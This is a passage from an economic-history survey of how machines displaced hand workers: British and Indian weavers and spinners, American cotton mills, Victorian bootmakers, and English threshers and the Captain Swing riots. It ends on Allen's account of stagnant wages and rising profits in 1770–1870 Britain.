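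No one took a census of handloom weavers, and the later figures come from estimates that the statistician G. H. Wood published in 1910. Much of *The Last Shift* (Timmins 1993) is about hand weavers who were still working in the mid-Victorian period, and historians now date the trade's disappearance later than they once did. But ordinary exits could explain the fall in numbers only if the true number in 1845 were more than twice Wood's estimate.

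The years from 1820 to 1835 pass the exit-rate test, yet the pay figures show that they were disastrous for weavers. The test compares jobs with workers, and a trade can keep all its workers if they will accept almost any pay. Allen's account implies that the low pay itself delayed the machines. The historian of steam power Nick von Tunzelmann argued that hand weaving was still competitive in the mid-1830s, and that power looms became cheaper only when high-pressure steam engines cut the cost of power in the 1840s. Lyons objected that von Tunzelmann had assumed one loom per factory weaver instead of two, and Allen agrees with Lyons. If von Tunzelmann was even partly right, though, the timing of the collapse in weavers' numbers is easier to understand.

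### Why weavers stayed

Better-paid work existed nearby. According to Turner, a factory weaver running four power looms in 1839 earned the equivalent of about 17 shillings for a 69-hour week, while most hand weavers earned 10 or less. But the first power-loom weavers in England and Scotland were nearly all women, with children to help them. In 1824 owners usually employed men in power weaving only as dressers, who prepared the warps. *Lancashire Cotton Industry* attributes this partly to the hand weavers' dislike of the factory, and finds that young men began to take up the work only some years later. A weaver's daughter could therefore take a factory job more easily than the weaver could.

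Poverty also kept people at the loom. Some weavers could have switched to another kind of cloth, but couldn't spare the few days to learn it or the 20 shillings to refit the loom. Others owed their employers money for advances. Still, whole villages did switch to linen. Weavers on heavy and highly skilled work had little reason to move, as the commissioners of 1839 found that they still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week. Coarse weaving needed neither strength nor skill, so it was the easiest to enter and had the worst pay.

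Turner notes that mill owners who had installed power looms still gave out work to hand weavers, and laid them off first when trade was bad. An idle handloom cost the mill owner nothing, because the weaver owned or rented it, while an idle power loom tied up his capital. So manufacturers could use hand weavers as a reserve for busy years, and this gave the weavers just enough work to stay in the trade.

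### Who got out

The cotton industry as a whole replaced the lost jobs. *The labouring classes in early industrial England, 1750-1850* puts employment in cotton factories at 114,000 in 1815 and 331,000 in 1850, an increase larger than the total loss of handloom jobs. But 57 percent of the factory workers in 1850 were women and girls, and the figures do not show how many had once been hand weavers. The clearest case of weavers moving directly into the new jobs is the woollen cloth trade of the West of England. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that hand weavers there who already worked in factories apparently moved to power looms as the owners installed them. Weavers who worked in their own cottages did much worse.

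The historian E. P. Thompson argued in 1963 that the weavers died out, as some died of old age without successors and others died early from the effects of poverty. Later historians have disputed his dates and his explanation, and Bythell set out in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969) to challenge several accepted views of the group. The Open University account defends Thompson, citing deaths of children and young adults in 1826 parish records, but concedes that researchers have gathered surprisingly little data on whether weavers died early.

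The limited evidence suggests that weavers' experiences differed by age and ability. *Lancashire Cotton Industry* describes the most alert weavers leaving for other trades while people who could hardly find work elsewhere came in. Timmins connects the start of the decline in cotton hand weaving with the upturn in trade of the mid-1830s. If he is right, numbers fell rapidly partly because the boom had finally given many weavers other work to go to. Mokyr and colleagues' claim of recovery within a generation rests on a study of Lancashire weaving families by Lyons, whose dissertation also supplied Allen's mill costs.

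The weavers' children started at a disadvantage, as the inquiries found that many had stopped getting any schooling because their parents were too poor. Brown (1990) finds that average living standards in the cotton industry, including handloom workers, improved only in the 1840s. Most of the hand weavers had gone by then, so part of the improvement may reflect the disappearance of the poorest group. But hand weaving was still well established in one Blackburn settlement in 1851, and isolated weavers went on until the end of the century, according to the local-history site Cottontown.

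Victorian bootmakers lost a similar craft much more gradually. Hillary Vipond's doctoral thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2024), uses census records to show that England lost 152,000 artisan bootmaking jobs between 1851 and 1911 and gained 144,000 new ones, mostly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. Vipond follows individuals from one census to the next and finds that established bootmakers, especially men, rarely lost their trade, but young men stopped entering it. The newsletter Platypus Economics reports that about two-thirds of the old craft jobs disappeared in those sixty years, a decline of less than 2 percent a year, which was slow enough for ordinary departures from the trade to absorb. Binders, the women who sewed boot uppers by hand, had a harder time. Sewing machines reached the English trade by 1858, and Vipond (2020), in a preliminary account of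 the research, found that nearly every county lost 90 percent of its binders and estimated that about 30,000 women became unemployed. Binders could in principle have become machinists, but most would have had to move to one of the two counties where the factories were.

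## Power looms, cloth prices and jobs in the United States and India

Power looms ended hand weaving in Britain, but in the United States cotton mills that used them added jobs for about a century. In India, machine-made yarn and cloth destroyed most hand spinning and reduced hand weaving for a few decades, and the new mills hired few people by comparison. The machines were much the same everywhere, and the differences came from how much more cloth people bought as it became cheaper, how many hand workers there were to displace, and where the mills were.

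### Why American mills kept hiring

An American weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much cloth an hour as a hand weaver had a century earlier, according to the economist James Bessen's *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008). In *Automation and Jobs* (2017), Bessen finds that output per hour across the cotton industry rose nearly thirtyfold over the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. So although each yard took about a thirtieth of the labour, the cloth Americans bought took at least three times as many hours to make as before.

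Bessen explains this with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1844 that people put the same good to many uses and value some of them more than others. A first set of clothes is worth buying even when cloth is very expensive, but curtains are worth buying only when it is cheap. If people buy cloth for every use worth more than its price p, demand is the share of possible uses that are worth more than p:

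D(p) = 1 − F(p)

Here F(p) is the share of uses worth less than p. The price elasticity of demand follows from this, with f(p) as the density of uses worth about p:

ε = p × f(p) ÷ (1 − F(p))

When cloth is expensive, people buy it for very few uses, so a small price cut adds many new uses relative to the existing ones and demand is highly elastic. Once cloth is cheap, people already buy it for nearly every use, and further cuts add little. Bessen assumes that the values people place on these uses follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and fits it to American data on cloth and productivity. He estimates an elasticity of 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995.

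Under the employment formula A^(ε − 1), doubling productivity multiplies jobs by 2.19 at the 1810 elasticity of demand and by 0.51 at the 1995 elasticity. Steady improvement in machines therefore creates jobs at first and later destroys them. Bessen concludes that when demand is elastic, faster technical change makes employment grow faster.

Population growth, which the formula leaves out, also kept the mills hiring. If productivity grows by 3 percent a year, roughly its rate in American cotton textiles from 1820 to 1900, and population grows by 2 percent, jobs keep increasing until the elasticity falls to about a third. Without population growth, they would stop increasing when it fell to one. Bessen includes population when he predicts employment, so this does not contradict his estimates. But mill employment would have peaked earlier in a country with a stable population.

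Bessen's data also cannot show that falling prices caused the changes in cloth demand. As a check, he predicted demand from the calendar year instead of productivity, and the two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.971. He takes this as a sign that demand shocks have not distorted his predictions. But anything that changed steadily over two centuries, such as incomes or habits of dress, would fit nearly as well.

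Bessen writes that employment grew alongside productivity for a century or more. American mills began using power looms in 1814, so employment peaked around the 1910s or later. The industry, which by 1950 also wove synthetic fibres, had 350,000 production workers that year, 120,000 in 1995 and 16,000 in 2011.

Few Americans lost work as cotton weavers when the mills opened, because few had made cotton cloth by hand. Bessen estimates that making cotton cloth at home took the equivalent of 5,600 full-time workers in 1820, and that little was still made at home by 1830. Britain, by contrast, had 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820. American households also made wool and linen cloth, mostly for their own use. Counts of mill jobs leave out the work these households gave up as cotton became cheaper.

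Bessen (2018) also argues in *AI and Jobs* that elastic demand creates jobs in an occupation only if people still do part of the work. Weavers were still needed to run power looms. He finds that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation.

### Learning to run more looms

Looms per weaver rose about sevenfold over the century, and output per loom nearly fourfold. Bessen calculates that the major inventions only about doubled the number of looms a weaver could run. He attributes most of the remaining increase to skill. A power loom stopped whenever its bobbin ran out or a thread broke, and the weaver had to notice the problem, fix it and restart the loom while watching the others. A beginner might keep her looms running only 20 percent of the time. She improved over six months or longer, and learning on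 three or four looms took even more time.

The clearest evidence that learning raised weavers' output comes from the payroll of a mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, between 1833 and 1855. The mill kept the same looms throughout, apart from small alterations. In 1842, during a depression, it gave each weaver three looms instead of two. The weavers couldn't keep up, so the mill slowed the looms by about 15 percent and took about a year and a half to return them to the old speed. From 1835 to 1855 output per weaver-hour grew by 2.9 percent a year. Inventions and other technical changes contributed at most 0.3 percentage points of this, and the substitution of capital for labour about 0.1, so most of the growth came from learning. Bessen attributes one third to one half of technical progress in weaving over the whole century to skills that workers learned on the job.

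Some historians attribute the gains to harder work, arguing that the mills replaced literate farm women with poorer Irish immigrants who were less able to resist. But when the mill introduced the third loom, 95 percent of its weavers were still literate, native-born women. Output per loom also fell just when the pay per yard was highest, which is the opposite of what extra effort would produce. Bessen accepts that weavers may also have worked harder, and the payroll is not enough to determine exactly how much of the gains came from effort.

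Mill owners could have given weavers a third loom earlier, but it would not have been profitable. Mills lost output while a weaver learned, and before 1842 cloth was worth more relative to wages and weavers left sooner. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, finds that after 1842 mills hired more local residents, who stayed longer, although those who could not read learned more slowly.

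The weavers received little of the gain. By January 1843 the mill had cut the pay per yard by 28 percent, so a weaver running three looms at the old speed made 50 percent more cloth for about 8 percent more money. Between 1835 and 1855 output per weaver-hour rose by nearly 80 percent but hourly pay rose by only 9.6 percent, while an index of wages for unskilled men rose by 23 percent. Unskilled American wages rose 2.3-fold over the century, but a woman who started at Lowell in 1835 would probably have left the mill long before she saw much of that increase.

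### Indian spinners and weavers

Early in the eighteenth century, India was one of the main exporters of cotton cloth. Its hand workers first lost foreign customers, then had to compete with British yarn and cloth at home. Like hand workers in Britain, they earned what was left of the selling price after paying for materials, so cheap yarn hurt spinners but helped weavers, and cheap cloth hurt weavers.

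Tirthankar Roy (2011), in *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940*, used data on the production and use of cotton to estimate how much cloth India made. Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, adjusted Roy's later output figures and divided them by estimated output per worker to calculate how many people made the cloth.

| Year | Hand spinners (millions) | Hand weavers (millions) | Handloom cloth (million sq yd) | Net cloth imports (million sq yd) | Mill workers (millions) |
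|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 4.35 | 2.65 | 1,066 | −25 | 0 |
| 1860 | 4.54 | 2.57 | 1,035 | 825 | 0 |
| 1880 | 2.89 | 1.68 | 677 | 1,332 | 0.04 |
| 1900 | about 0.8 | 2.84 | 1,144 | 2,118 | 0.16 |
| 1940 | 0.81 | 2.10 | 1,945 | 535 | 0.53 |

Hand spinning in India collapsed after 1860, and the new mills replaced few of the jobs. In 1900 about 133,000 spinning mill workers made more than three times as much yarn as 4.5 million hand spinners had made in 1860. If hand spinners had left the trade only at an ordinary rate of 3 percent a year, about 1.6 million of those working in 1880 would have remained in 1900, about twice as many as there probably were. The number of hand spinners in 1900 is a guess from later output, but ordinary exits could explain the fall only if that guess were far too low.

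Hand spinners survived until the 1860s partly because British machines worked poorly with India's short cotton fibres. During the American Civil War, British mills lost their usual supply and adapted their machinery to Indian cotton. Demand for this cotton stayed high after the war, so the spinners lost their cheap material as well as their market. Mill yarn was also stronger and more even, and hand weavers bought it eagerly. An official in the weaving city of Dacca reported that machine-spun yarn had arrived there as early as 1824.

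Handloom cloth was harder to replace because the power loom, though fast on plain cloth, lost its advantage on patterned or coloured cloth, which needed frequent changes of thread. Men's dhotis were usually plain and women's saris usually decorated, so mills took more of the market for dhotis. Nagar finds that from 1900 to 1938 Indians bought the two kinds of cloth in nearly constant proportions even as their relative prices changed, which suggests that few people substituted one for the other.

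After 1900 Indian handloom weavers lost jobs as many of them adopted the flying shuttle, an eighteenth-century British device that sends the thread across the loom faster. By Nagar's figures, output per weaver rose 2.3-fold from 1900 to 1940 but sales of handloom cloth rose only 1.7-fold, so the number of weavers fell from 2.84 million to 2.10 million. If prices fell in step with productivity, the price elasticity of demand was about 0.6. In one town in central India, weavers saw their prices fall after officials gave them flying shuttles, and their caste resolved to burn the shuttles.

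In the 593 observations that Nagar collected, weavers' average earnings, measured in rice, did not fall between 1800 and 1940. But a weaver who kept making plain cloth like the imports would have lost much of his income between 1840 and 1880. Most weavers of such cloth switched to other cloth or left the trade. The average therefore describes those who were still weaving, and we can learn little from it about those who had left.

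### The dispute over when India lost its industry

*'Deindustrialization' Revisited* (2008), a study of weavers in the Central Provinces, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark in 1853 that the British had broken up the Indian handloom. The economist Amiya Bagchi made the first serious attempt to measure the loss in 1976, by comparing a British survey of Gangetic Bihar, in eastern India, made in 1809–13 with the census of 1901. According to Scroll.in, his figures show that the share of the population working in hand spinning and weaving fell from 18.6 percent to 8.5 percent between the two dates.

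Critics soon challenged the comparison, including Vicziany (1979), who questioned Bagchi's methods in *The Deindustrialization of India in the Nineteenth Century*. A surveyor's estimate and a census may count part-time spinners differently. Figures for two dates ninety years apart also cannot show when the fall happened.

The combined figure also doesn't separate spinning from weaving. If nearly two-thirds of Bihar's textile workers were spinners, as in India as a whole in 1860, the loss of spinning alone would have reduced the 18.6 percent to about 7 percent. Bagchi's figures are therefore compatible with Roy's evidence that most weavers kept their trade.

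Clingingsmith and Williamson (2004), in *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule*, define deindustrialisation as a movement of labour from manufacturing into farming. It is "weak" if only manufacturing's share of workers falls and "strong" if the number of manufacturing workers falls too. They estimate that India's share of world industrial output fell from about 25 percent in 1750 to 2 percent in 1900. Much of that fall would have happened even if Indian output had stayed the same, because industry elsewhere grew quickly.

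*Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008) dates the greatest losses to about 1750–1860 and gives two causes. First, the break-up of the Mughal empire and more frequent droughts made grain more expensive, which raised textile labour costs and made Indian cloth less competitive abroad. After about 1810, the main cause was that world cloth prices fell relative to those of the farm goods India exported, so it paid better to grow crops and import cloth.

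Nagar disputes the dates. Hand weavers in Bengal used 23 to 25 million pounds of yarn a year in the first half of the eighteenth century and nearly 30 million for some decades after 1757, when British rule there began. Apart from a small drop early in the nineteenth century, their yarn use did not fall until the 1860s. On these figures, falling exports hurt weavers who had specialised in foreign markets, but home demand made up for most of the loss.

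The two accounts are partly compatible, because a stable number of weavers in a growing population is a falling share, but they differ on absolute losses before 1860, where the evidence is weakest. Roy's earliest output figures depend on assumptions about how much cotton India grew or how much cloth each person bought. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, also find a small decline in industrial output in the first three decades of the nineteenth century, which they call "strong" deindustrialisation. For the loss of spinning jobs, by far the largest loss, Nagar's later date is more convincing. He has since published new employment estimates for 1800–1940 in *Indian deindustrialization revisited* (2026).

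### Where the displaced went

Many Indian weavers went into farm work. A school textbook from NCERT, India's national education council, quotes an 1872 census report on the Koshtis, a weaving community in the Central Provinces. According to the report, they could not compete with Manchester cloth and had moved in large numbers to Berar, a cotton-growing region, to work as day labourers.

Nagar finds that less skilled weavers often moved between weaving and farm labour as prices changed, and that both paid about the same low wage. This made it easier to leave weaving, but former weavers then competed with labourers who already earned very little. Skilled weavers earned more and rarely farmed, and most of them made cloth that the power loom could not copy. Some of the 1.2 million people who took up weaving between 1880 and 1900 may have been returning to it, though no one has followed individuals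 to find out.

Spinners had fewer choices. Nagar thinks their loss was small for Indian society as a whole, because they had earned so little, but serious for the poorest individuals. Spinners' pay had to fall a long way before they gave up spinning, which suggests they had little other work available. Some women kept spinning because family custom barred them from any other paid work.

In Dacca, famous for its fine muslins, the export trade employed about 25,200 weavers and 80,000 spinners in 1776. Nagar estimates that by 1846 the trade had lost about half of its weaving jobs and more than nine-tenths of its spinning jobs. Weavers could turn to coarser cloth for local customers, at lower pay, but spinners of fine yarn who turned to coarse yarn could expect to lose at least half their income.

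### Customers and competitors abroad

British employment figures include the Lancashire mill workers who made cloth for India, but not the Indians who stopped weaving it, so they can make a machine look better for jobs than it is. Suppose two countries each have 100 weavers, and each weaver makes one unit of cloth. The first country doubles its output per worker, the price halves, and world demand has an elasticity of 0.5. The world then buys 283 units instead of 200. If the first country supplies them all, it needs 141 weavers, a gain of 41, and the second country loses all 100. An economist with data only from the first country would see a growing industry and infer that demand was elastic, although the world has lost 59 of its 200 weaving jobs.

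India's net cloth imports in 1860 equalled the output of about two million hand weavers, at Nagar's rate of roughly 400 square yards a year each. Yet India had almost as many weavers in 1860 as in 1820, so most of the imported cloth added to what Indians wore instead of replacing what weavers made. The weavers' losses came mainly in the next twenty years, as imports kept growing and Indian mills also began to compete with them.

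Nagar also uses a model of the Indian economy to test whether trade or technology caused the job losses. He compares what happened with two hypothetical Indias closed to trade, one with modern textile machinery and one without, and finds that technology was the main cause. Even without British imports, then, Indian mills would have displaced the hand spinners. Trade still affected who got the new jobs, because the mill jobs making India's imported cloth were in Lancashire. India also exported over two-fifths of the yarn its mills made in 1900, so some of the spinners those mills displaced probably lived in other countries.

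American mills later lost work in the same way. American cotton and synthetic textile mills lost 104,000 production jobs between 1995 and 2011, and Bessen attributes only about a third of that loss to productivity. Most of the other jobs disappeared because clothing factories moved abroad and bought their cloth there. Trade figures for cloth captured little of this, because the foreign cloth arrived as finished clothes. Imports of cloth itself were small, at 8.9 percent by Bessen's measure in 2005.

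## Threshing machines in rural England, 1786–1834

While women in English villages were losing their winter spinning, many of the men were losing their winter work of threshing. Labourers separated the grain from the ear and husk by spreading the cut corn on a barn floor and beating it with a flail, a stick hinged to a long handle. Unlike the harvest, threshing could wait until winter, when farms had little else for men to do. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that it provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income (cited in Caprettini and Voth, 2020, *Rage against the Machines*). A landowner near Canterbury described a parish without machines where 23 barns gave at least fifteen men work until May. Farmers hired many of these men by the day, week or season, so a man with no corn to thresh might have no winter wage.

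### Meikle's machine

Andrew Meikle of East Lothian, in Scotland, built the first effective threshing machine in 1786. A worker fed corn between two small rollers to a large revolving drum, whose beaters knocked out the grain. Macdonald's *The Progress of the Early Threshing Machine* describes earlier failures. One machine probably ground the grain into coarse flour, and another, which swung mechanical flails, was liable to fall apart.

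A threshing machine could cost £100 to £150, many times the price of a plough or a cart. It spread first near where it was invented. Collins finds in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* that by 1815 most large grain farms in northern England and southern Scotland had one. Farmers in the south were slower to adopt it, though adoption picked up after 1810 as machines became cheaper and more reliable. According to Macdonald, the flail remained the main threshing tool in many parts of England for another half-century.

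Caprettini and Voth estimate that horse-driven threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold and water-driven ones about tenfold. These estimates are rough because the county farm surveys they come from gave enough detail on only 24 horse-driven machines and three water-driven ones. Macdonald distrusts such reports altogether. Three writers who favoured the machine described similar four-horse models, but the costs they gave for threshing a quarter of grain (eight bushels) ranged from under 3 pence to about a shilling.

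Even the lower estimate implies a large loss of work. A fivefold rise in output per worker removes four-fifths of the labour needed to thresh the same amount of grain. Higher demand for grain could replace few of the lost jobs, because threshing was only one of the costs of producing it and people don't eat much more bread when it becomes slightly cheaper. Farmers also gave part of the remaining work to women and boys. Local blacksmiths, millwrights and carpenters gained some work building the machines, but labourers who had threshed by hand could not easily switch to it.

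### The Captain Swing riots

In August 1830 riots broke out around Elham, a village in Kent, and soon spread across much of the country. By the end of 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, most of them before May 1831. Farm labourers and village craftsmen set fires, demanded higher wages and forced out the officials who ran poor relief. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Farmers received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", an invented leader who gave the riots their name.

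Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage. The government responded slowly at first, then sent in the army and local militias. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities commuted most of them. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017, revised October 2019), an earlier version of the study, attributes the end of the protests largely to the return of farm work in the spring of 1831, which fits a grievance about winter work.

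But the unrest had other possible causes. The harvest of 1830 was poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived. Irish migrants competed for farm work, and enclosure, the conversion of common land into private fields, had taken away land where labourers had grazed a cow or a few sheep. The parliamentary inquiry that followed mostly blamed the system of poor relief. Historians have long counted the machines among the causes without being able to measure how much they mattered.

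### Counting machines and riots

Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the phrase "threshing machine". Most of the 549 advertisements they found offered farms for sale or lease with a machine among the assets. They added the machines named in the county surveys and matched the combined list to a database of riots from 1830 to 1832. They found a machine in 5.3 percent of the 9,674 parishes in their sample of England and Wales, and 86 percent of the parishes had no riot.

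Riots occurred in 13.6 percent of parishes with no recorded threshing machine and 26.1 percent of parishes with at least one. Each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, after adjusting for population density, the share of workers in farming, the ratio of men to women, and distance from Elham and from the nearest newspaper town. The average parish had 0.31 riots.

Part of the link between threshing machines and riots is unavoidable, because machines could be broken only in parishes that had them. A longer version of *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2019) therefore separates attacks on threshing machines from all other incidents. About three-quarters of the extra riots linked to the machines were other incidents, such as arson and threatening letters.

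They also link the machines to unemployment, using parish replies to the same 1834 poor-relief inquiry that Schneider used to reconstruct women's work. The published figures are 7.6 percent winter unemployment where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, with no difference in summer. These figures are almost certainly mislabelled, because average winter unemployment in the parishes with data was 12.8 percent, which is impossible if both groups were below 8 percent. In the 2019 revision of the discussion paper, unemployment was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and this gap was 2.1 points wider where there were machines.

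For every hundred labourers, about two more were out of work each winter in a parish with a recorded machine than in a parish without one. That seems small for a machine that removed four-fifths of the threshing work on a farm, but the true effect could be larger. One machine might serve one farm while men with flails worked on the others in the parish. Some of the parishes without a recorded machine must have had one, which narrows the measured difference. Rioters had also destroyed hundreds of machines by 1834, and the inquiry asked how many labourers were "generally out of employment", so it could miss men who threshed for three days a week instead of six. However, only about 600 parishes gave usable answers, and they were not a random sample.

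### Using soil to isolate the effect of machines

A simple comparison of parishes with and without threshing machines could understate or overstate the machines' effect on riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared their workers, which would hide some of the effect. Something else, such as a harsh local employer, may have led to both machines and riots, which would exaggerate it.

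Caprettini and Voth use soil type as an instrumental variable for the number of threshing machines, because neither farmers nor labourers could control it. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. They argue that heavy clay in Britain held water and was hard to work, so farmers preferred to sow wheat on lighter land. Parishes with a larger share of heavy soil should therefore have had fewer machines. They measure this share using a modern geological map.

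The first stage of the method checks this prediction. After the usual adjustments, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded threshers than a parish with none, about half the average of 0.062. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instrument predicts adoption, is 17.7. Economists often treat anything below 10 as too weak. Parishes entirely on heavy soil also had 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, then dividing one difference by the other gives the effect of a machine:

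0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per recorded thresher

Most of the checks support the instrument. Heavy soil had almost no relation to poor-relief spending, population density, the share of workers in farming or the share of land under cereals. Before 1830 it had no significant relation to riots either, although riots were so rare then that the test could easily miss a relation.

The link from soil to wheat is less convincing. To confirm it, Caprettini and Voth compare sales in 174 market towns. Markets near parishes entirely on heavy soil sold only about 5 to 7 percent less wheat, relative to oats, than markets near parishes with none, yet the heavy-soil parishes had about half as many recorded machines. Market sales are a rough measure of what one parish grew, which may explain some of the mismatch. But soil could also have affected the size of farms or the amount of winter fieldwork, and the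 checks cover neither. If light land had bigger farms with more hired men, it could have had more riots even without machines.

### Why the two estimates are so far apart

The estimate based on soil is more than sixteen times the ordinary estimate. Caprettini and Voth offer three reasons. First, their count of machines has many gaps, which weakens any simple correlation. Second, farmers who feared riots avoided machines, which lowers the ordinary estimate but not the one based on soil. Third, the soil estimate describes only those parishes that adopted machines because their land suited wheat. These parishes needed many workers in summer, so a machine would leave unusually many men idle in winter.

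All three are plausible, but missing machines inflate the soil estimate as well as weakening the ordinary one. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had appeared in the advertisements. If newspapers and surveys recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, a difference in soil associated with one more recorded machine is associated with about nine more actual machines. The estimate of 6.4 riots per recorded machine then falls to about 0.7 per actual machine, much closer to the ordinary estimate.

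This correction still doesn't show how many riots the estimate explains in total. Multiplying the average number of recorded machines per parish by the effect of each gives the average number of riots per parish due to machines, which can be compared with the actual average of 0.308.

| Estimate | Extra riots per recorded thresher | Implied share of all riots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, comparing parishes within regions | 0.35 | 7% |
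| Ordinary, with parish controls | 0.39 | 8% |
| Soil instrument, comparing parishes within counties | 4.4 | 89% |
| Soil instrument, with parish controls | 6.4 | 128% |

The estimate implies that machines caused 128 percent of the riots, which is impossible. Counting more machines would not change this figure, because the estimated effect of each would fall in proportion. The estimate may be too high because soil affected riots in other ways, or because the effect in wheat parishes does not apply to the rest. It is also imprecise. Neighbouring parishes tend to resemble each other, and when Caprettini and Voth allow for this over distances of up to 100 kilometres, the 95 percent range runs from about 0.4 riots per thresher, which is the ordinary estimate, to about 12.

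They also calculate that soil's direct effect on riots would have to be about three-quarters of the total association between soil and riots before their result lost statistical significance. This is good evidence that machines had some effect, but a much smaller direct effect of soil would change the estimate of its size. If the direct effect were half the total association, the estimate would fall from 6.4 to 3.2.

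The machines very probably caused some of the riots. The ordinary estimate of 7 or 8 percent is likely too low because many machines are missing from the count, but the data aren't good enough to tell whether the true share was nearer a fifth or a half.

### Common land and nearby towns

The effect of a threshing machine depended on what else a labourer could live on. Caprettini and Voth divide the parishes by how much common land had been enclosed. In the December 2019 version, each thresher was associated with about 0.6 more riots where enclosure was above the median and about 0.2 more where it was below. A family that still had a cow on the common could better survive a winter without threshing work. The measure of enclosure is coarse because it covers whole districts and is partly estimated from county averages.

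Nearby industry had a similar effect. Caprettini and Voth measure the distance from each parish to the closest of 15 manufacturing centres, including Manchester, Leeds, Birmingham and London. In the more distant half of parishes, each threshing machine was associated with 0.46 to 0.54 more riots, compared with 0.17 to 0.18 in the nearer half. They interpret this to mean that men who could find work in a town left instead of rioting.

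Towns weakened the connection between machines and riots, but they did not make the countryside calmer overall. The nearer parishes averaged 0.307 riots and the more distant ones 0.308. The comparison also relies on the ordinary estimates, because soil predicts adoption too poorly within each half, and Caprettini and Voth call the results suggestive. They have no records of who moved, so they can't show that displaced threshers found jobs in the towns. Farmers near a town may instead have paid more in winter to keep their workers.

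The locations of the machines and the riots offer some support for this. Northern England adopted threshing machines early, but the riots were concentrated in Kent, Sussex, Hampshire, Berkshire, Wiltshire and Norfolk. Most of the 15 manufacturing centres were in the north and the Midlands. Other differences between the regions could explain the pattern, but machines alone were probably not enough to start a revolt.

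Moving was also harder for a thresher than for someone who had lost his work all year round. Farmers still needed him at harvest, and under the Poor Laws a parish had to support its own residents but not outsiders. A man who left in November to look for work risked losing his claim to relief. The economic historian George Boyer argues that the Poor Laws did not slow overall migration from the countryside to the towns, but they may still have discouraged moves between villages.

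### After the riots

The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought the riots had delayed the labourers' replacement by machines, and wrote in 1952 that threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. Voth and Caprettini test this in a discussion paper, revised in October 2019, whose abstract reports that adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in areas with riots. They collected advertisements for threshing and mowing machines from eight of the years between 1832 and 1853. Among parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine, one at the average distance from the riots adopted 42 percent more machines than one where a riot had occurred. In a separate test on a wider set of parishes, one at the average distance of 32 kilometres was home to a third more inventors with patents in the ten years or so after the riots than one where a riot had occurred.

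The December 2019 version and the published article omit this analysis, and the journal's abstract of Caprettini and Voth does not make the claim. Neither version gives a reason for the change. The article is short, so the analysis may have been cut for space. The evidence was also weaker than that for the riots themselves, because it had no instrument and riot areas could have differed from their neighbours in other ways. After 1830 a farmer might also have preferred not to advertise that he owned a threshing machine. "Decades" fits the machine data, which cover two decades, but the patent data end in 1843.

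If the slowdown was real, the riots kept the flail in use for longer, so more of the older labourers could finish their working lives with it, as they could have if the machines had spread slowly without the riots. This would be an unusual case of displaced workers slowing the spread of a technology. Rioters were punished with prison and transportation to Australia.

Nobody knows how long the winter unemployment lasted. Machines spread faster in the south after 1810, and the gap was still there in 1834, so it probably lasted more than twenty years in some villages. No comparable survey followed to show when the gap closed. The 1834 figures count labourers by parish without naming them, so they cannot show whether the same men were idle every winter or whether older threshers had more trouble than younger ones.

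## British wages and profits, 1770–1870

Hand spinners, handloom weavers and threshers were a minority of British workers. If the machines that displaced them had quickly raised pay for everyone else, the country could have recovered even though they did not. But the most widely used wage figures show that an ordinary worker's pay bought only about 9 percent more in 1830 than in 1780. Historians disagree about whether employers took the gains from the new technology or whether those gains were small.

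### Allen's claim

*Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (Allen 2005) calculates that British output per worker rose by 37 percent between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Robert Allen named this period of slow wage growth "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who argued in an 1845 book that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by 12 percent between 1780 and 1840. Wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90 percent.

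Nobody recorded profits for the whole economy, so Allen estimated them. He multiplied the average wage by the number of workers and the average rent by the area of farmland, subtracted both from national income, and counted the rest as profit. By his estimates, profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the middle of the nineteenth, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent. An underestimate of total wages would make profits look too high by the same amount.

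### How a shortage of capital could hold wages down

Allen's explanation begins with the faster pace of invention after 1800. He treats an invention as if it added workers, because 100 people with a better machine can do what 110 did before. The economy therefore behaved as if its workforce had begun to grow faster than its stock of machines, buildings and roads.

Employers had few ways to economise on capital, since a new job in a growing town required a house and a street as well as a place in a mill. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily employers can replace labour with capital, or the reverse. If the elasticity is 1, capital's share of income stays the same when capital becomes scarce. Allen estimates that it was about 0.2 in 1810. At that value, scarcity raises the return on capital so much that its owners receive a larger share of income and workers a smaller one.

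The higher profits then paid for the missing capital. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that landlords and capitalists did all the saving. He estimates how much they saved from data for 1770–1913:

investment as a share of national income = 0.138 × land's share + 0.196 × capital's share

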